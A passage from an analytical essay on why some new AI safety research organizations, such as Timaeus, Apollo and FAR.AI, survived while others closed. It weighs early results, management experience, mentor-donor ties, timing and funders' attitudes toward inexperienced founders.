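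Timaeus started with the narrowest plan of the groups that lasted. It proposed a six-month project to test whether neural networks form their internal structure in phase transitions (sudden changes during training). If they do, researchers might be able to detect when a model is about to acquire a dangerous ability. Timaeus planned to begin with small models that researchers already partly understood, and to measure its progress by the papers it submitted to conferences or journals.

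Timaeus also said the idea could fail if phase transitions were uncommon or were not a good target for alignment research. One reader asked whether anyone had shown that they occur in realistic networks. A respondent, apparently Murfet, replied that nobody had shown this for the kind of transition the theory describes, but that he was reasonably confident such transitions existed.

About six months after receiving its first funding, Timaeus called the project a major success because the theory's main predictions had held in several settings. This was its own assessment, and it had not finished one planned step, a way to classify the parts of a network that change in each transition. Still, it had answered its original question, and funders could read the papers.

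Timaeus's other work was less narrow. Its launch announcement listed five events for 2023, including two conferences, a retreat and a hackathon. Its 2024 proposal contained four projects. In August 2026 Hoogland reported that the team had never begun one and had not built the tool promised for another. The other two had contributed to published papers. Timaeus kept the same theory throughout but was willing to apply it differently.

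FAR.AI and Apollo had broader research plans than Timaeus, but both soon produced something outsiders could judge. FAR.AI had its Go result within about four months of its public launch, and Apollo presented its deception demonstration at the UK summit about five months after its own. Coordinal got its best benchmark score only in its final months. Elverlin had a single question but could not answer it until OpenAI released a better model.

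So an early result fits the cases better than a narrow agenda does, though it cannot explain all the funding. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 before the six-month project had finished, so the result could have influenced only later grants, including the two from Coefficient Giving. The timing supports this explanation better for FAR.AI, because the Go attack came before its income rose sharply in 2023.

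Redwood and Arkose were exceptions. Redwood concentrated on one project at first, missed its goal and still received another $10 million. A good result helps only if funders care about what was measured. Arkose closed for lack of money even though most participants who gave feedback said their first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety.

Hobbhahn's advice to founders matches Timaeus's start quite closely. He suggested that two to five people work together for half a year on independent funding, then form a permanent organization if they get on well and find a good agenda, and disband otherwise. Such a trial limits the money and time spent on a weak idea, though it doesn't improve the idea.

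### Managers and senior researchers

Experienced staff may be managers, who can run an organization, or senior researchers, who can decide what it should study. Timaeus had some management experience from the start. Stan van Wingerden, who handled its operations and finances, had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, and Jesse Hoogland had co-founded a health-technology start-up. Apollo had a chief operating officer within two months. Coordinal had nobody with comparable management experience.

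FAR.AI is a less clear case, because Karl Berzins may or may not have managed an organization before. Conjecture had an experienced manager among its founders, but it changed its agenda after about a year and lost many of its interpretability researchers. Good management apparently did not make up for its lack of senior alignment researchers.

Experienced people may also prefer groups that already look financially secure. Open Philanthropy awarded Apollo its first grant in June 2023, and the earliest firm evidence that Chris Akin had joined as chief operating officer is from July. He may have committed earlier, or he may have waited until the money was secure. Apollo's warning to donors about short runways also suggests this preference, and FAR.AI added most of its executives after it was well funded.

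Timaeus had the same difficulty with senior researchers. In February 2024, it said that it was mainly short of people who could set research directions and lead projects, and that it would eventually lose excellent researchers because of its low pay.

Murfet helped fill that gap in stages. He was on the core team in 2023 while still working at the University of Melbourne, so he could contribute without risking his salary. By 2026, according to Resolution, he had given up a tenured post and was Timaeus's head of research. A new group may find it easier to get part of a senior person's time than to hire one full-time.

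Having a manager early on probably helps a group last, and the groups in the table provide better evidence for this than for the value of official advisors. Senior research hires are harder to count as a cause, because a group often cannot attract them until it has begun to succeed.

### A mentor who was also a donor

Evan Hubinger supervised Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo, and Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, at MATS, and gave money to both groups. Richardson notes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that Hubinger had mentored Hoogland before donating. Timaeus then named Hubinger as an advisor. Because Timaeus received training, money, advice and a public endorsement from the same person, we cannot tell from its success which of these mattered most.

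Hubinger's money mattered far more to Timaeus than to Apollo. He very probably gave Timaeus $100,000, which was 69% of its first funding. His $100,000 for Apollo was about 4% of its early funding, and Apollo already had $2 million from elsewhere. Hoogland's list of payments to Timaeus does not name the donors, but it includes one of $100,000 and two of about $10,000. These amounts fit an offer by another regrantor, Rachel Weinberg, to add 10% to others' donations, which Hubinger accepted, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*.

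Hoogland told Manifund that the early support let Timaeus start months sooner than it otherwise would have.

A mentor may make a founder better at research, or may just be the first to notice that a founder is good. A mentor may also overrate people he likes. Manifund wanted mentors to spot good founders early, and saw a regrantor's personal network as a way to find projects that larger funders would miss. It said in 2025 that grants from Hubinger to his own former students were more exciting than a grant to MATS, because other funders knew less about them.

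Hubinger also thought mentoring itself mattered. In a Manifund comment on another grant, he wrote that independent alignment work without mentorship "doesn't have a fantastic track record". He supported that grant anyway, because the researcher had a solid record and someone he trusted had recommended the project. We would need to know how his other students fared, including those he chose not to fund, to tell good judgement from favouritism.

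Attending MATS was not enough by itself. Both of Coordinal's founders had attended it. Cadenza Labs, a research group that began in the same MATS round Hoogland attended, was still looking for money in autumn 2023, even though Hobbhahn wrote that he would give more than $500,000 each to Hoogland's research idea and the one behind Cadenza.

Other surviving groups also had founders known to someone involved in grantmaking. Adam Gleave had held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy and helped run the Long-Term Future Fund. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy publicly praised Redwood's team when the organization launched. By contrast, the funder who later rescued Coordinal had first turned down both founders.

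This pattern explains the outcomes at least as well as official advisors do, and the relationships came before the success. But people usually become known to funders by doing good work, so the link between relationships and success could partly reflect the founders' ability. The overlap also grows over time. By 2025, Hobbhahn had become a Manifund regrantor with at least $100,000 to give to others.

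### Earlier work in companies

The closed groups had some company experience, as Timaeus and Apollo did, so that experience alone doesn't seem to explain why those two lasted. Elverlin was a software developer, and Mehta had worked as a research engineer at a start-up.

Leading a company may prepare a founder better than working in one. That would fit Hoogland, van Wingerden and Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour, but not Apollo's Hobbhahn, whose known preparation was in research, or FAR.AI's Gleave, who had spent little time in industry. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* names eight people as successful founders in research-heavy roles, including Hobbhahn, Gleave and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris. A strong research record seems at least as common among successful founders as experience running a business, though Kidd's list leaves out founders who failed.

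### Good and bad timing

Apollo Research launched about five months before the UK government's AI Safety Summit and had a demonstration ready by then. Officials and journalists soon repeated its finding. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, cited the finding in a statement for a US Senate forum, and Gary Gensler, then head of the US financial markets regulator, mentioned it in a speech. The UK's new AI Safety Institute then paid Apollo to develop more tests. In January 2026, Apollo gave quickly growing market demand as its main reason for becoming a company.

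The same institute worked with Timaeus on a project to tell whether a model had learned a skill or just memorized a benchmark, and later gave Timaeus a grant. Researchers from the institute and Timaeus's staff also founded Resolution together. The institute did not yet exist when Apollo launched and Timaeus was planning its first project, so neither group could have counted on its support.

The two closed research groups had bad timing, because AI companies released products that made their work less necessary. GPT-4 answered Elverlin's question, and Claude Code replaced some of Coordinal's software. Better models made Apollo's work more necessary, because each new one gave it something else to test.

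Timing explains Apollo's growth better than having advisors does. It is a less convincing explanation for FAR.AI, because governments were not seeking research on defeating Go programs in 2022. Redwood's timing was mixed, since it raised its first money when funders were optimistic but later lost the grant it had expected from FTX's charitable fund.

The supply of grants fits the outcomes even less well. Timaeus and Apollo raised their first money in 2023, when funding was scarce. In a comment on Hobbhahn's essay that September, Cotra wrote that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical research grants. She had avoided open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications. Coordinal was looking for money in 2025 and early 2026, when Coefficient Giving was spending far more.

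If money had been the main constraint, Coordinal should have had the easier time. In 2023, grantmakers had little staff time and evaluating strangers took longer, so founders whom a grantmaker or regrantor already knew probably had an advantage.

### What founders and funders say mattered

Apollo Research's donors mostly cited its people and research plan as reasons to fund it. In comments on its application, Tristan Hume praised the founding employees' earlier work and the group's agenda. Marcus Abramovitch thought several of the team could have worked at leading AI companies, and trusted his own judgement of Hobbhahn's character. Hubinger thought Hobbhahn was competent to carry out the plan. None of the three mentioned an official advisor or gave the chief operating officer's experience as a reason. Hume also mentioned Apollo's London location, because a group there could hire people who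 would struggle to get an American visa.

Manifund also told its regrantors to "fund people, not projects", an approach common among start-up investors. This helps explain why a new group could raise money before it had results. Some of the factors in the table, such as a sponsor or a long runway, may therefore result from a funder's confidence in the founders.

Larger funders were more cautious about founders without experience. Cotra said that starting new organizations often brought complications, particularly when the founders were younger and less experienced. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for someone starting an organization than for the same person seeking money for training or a career change. It gave Mehta's lack of research experience as the reason for its decision on Coordinal. Resolution wrote in 2026 that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams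 was one limit on how much funders could spend.

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund took a similar position in 2023. Speaking only for himself, he guessed that even if the fund raised twice as much, it would probably support its existing grantees and more independent researchers before most new organizations.

Hobbhahn disagreed with this caution. He believed many people he knew could run an agenda for three to ten staff, even though they had never led research. He expected them to make many mistakes at first and learn from them. He wanted funders to offer fairly junior groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year if they had a reasonable plan. At the top of that range, a group of five would cost $1.5 million, about ten times what Timaeus started with.

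The two sides disagreed partly because they were considering different downsides. Hobbhahn thought little would be lost if more than half of new groups failed, because many of their staff would not otherwise have worked in AI safety, and the rest could find jobs elsewhere in the field. Cotra also considered the time her small team would need to judge each proposal. Mehta, whose own proposal had been turned down, thought donors' preference for research credentials and familiar ideas kept unusual work from getting started. His case is weak evidence for that, because AI companies were already building tools much like his.
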